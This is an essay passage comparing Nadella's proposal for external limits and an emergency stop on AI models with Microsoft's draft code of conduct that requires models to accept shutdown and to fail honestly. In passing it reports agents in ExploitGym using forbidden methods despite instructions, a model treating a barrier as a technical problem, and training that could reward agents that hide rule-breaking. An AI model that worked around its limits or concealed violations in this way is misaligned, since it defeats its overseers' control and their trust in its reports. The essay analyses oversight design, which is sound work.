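In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed treating advanced models as companies already treat powerful insiders, whose actions they limit and record. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he worries any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake, or that an attacker might gain control of it, though he doesn't think the models are malicious. His principle is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so he wants the limits on a model to sit outside the model, and a person with the right authority always to be able to stop it mid-task.

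This comparison with people makes no claim about motives, so it doesn't depend on who is right about civilisations or personas. It also deals with Taylor's overconfident agent, which can't carry out a foolish plan if it lacks the access. Two of Nadella's other principles suit the ways agents differ from employees. He says no important outcome should depend on a single model, which would make it easier to dismiss a model. He also says no model should check its own work. Two copies of one model may well share a blind spot, so his reasoning presumably rules out using one to check the other.

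But limits on access have never been the only restraint on human insiders. A bank clerk who finds a gap in the rules still has to think about prison, her next job and what her family would say. If an agent has none of these concerns, the limits are the only restraint left, and the agent may be better at finding gaps in them than the people who set them. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells companies the software in which they run models.

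A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers how a model itself should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

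The rule about failing directly addresses what went wrong in the summer of 2026. A reward for admitting failure deters only cheating that is unlikely to work. Under the code, an agent that can't do a task by permitted methods should say so regardless of its chance of getting away with a forbidden one, even if that chance is 99% and the task is worth a great deal.

Writing a code of conduct doesn't make a model follow it. The ExploitGym agents had instructions forbidding other methods, and hundreds of them used those methods anyway. The code could be more effective if developers use it in training and score an honest failure higher than a success that breaks the rules. They would have to recognise broken rules when scoring each run, or they would reward the agents that hide them best. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the 37-page draft, but Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code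 of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the company intends it to guide development from 2027.

The model also has to recognise when something is a rule. OpenAI's long-running model, which had conflicting instructions about where to post its result, treated the barrier in its way as a technical problem. But an agent that treated every error message as a prohibition would be useless, because getting past errors is most of what people want agents for. Nadella's approach of limiting access requires much less judgement from the model, because the limits work whether or not the model understands the reason for them.

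The two proposals fail in different circumstances, so a company has good reason to use both. Nadella's limits fail if an agent finds a way around them, but the code is supposed to produce an agent that doesn't try. If training doesn't instil the code, the limits may still hold. Only the code has a drawback for customers on ordinary tasks, because they would be paying for an agent that sometimes reports that it couldn't do the job.
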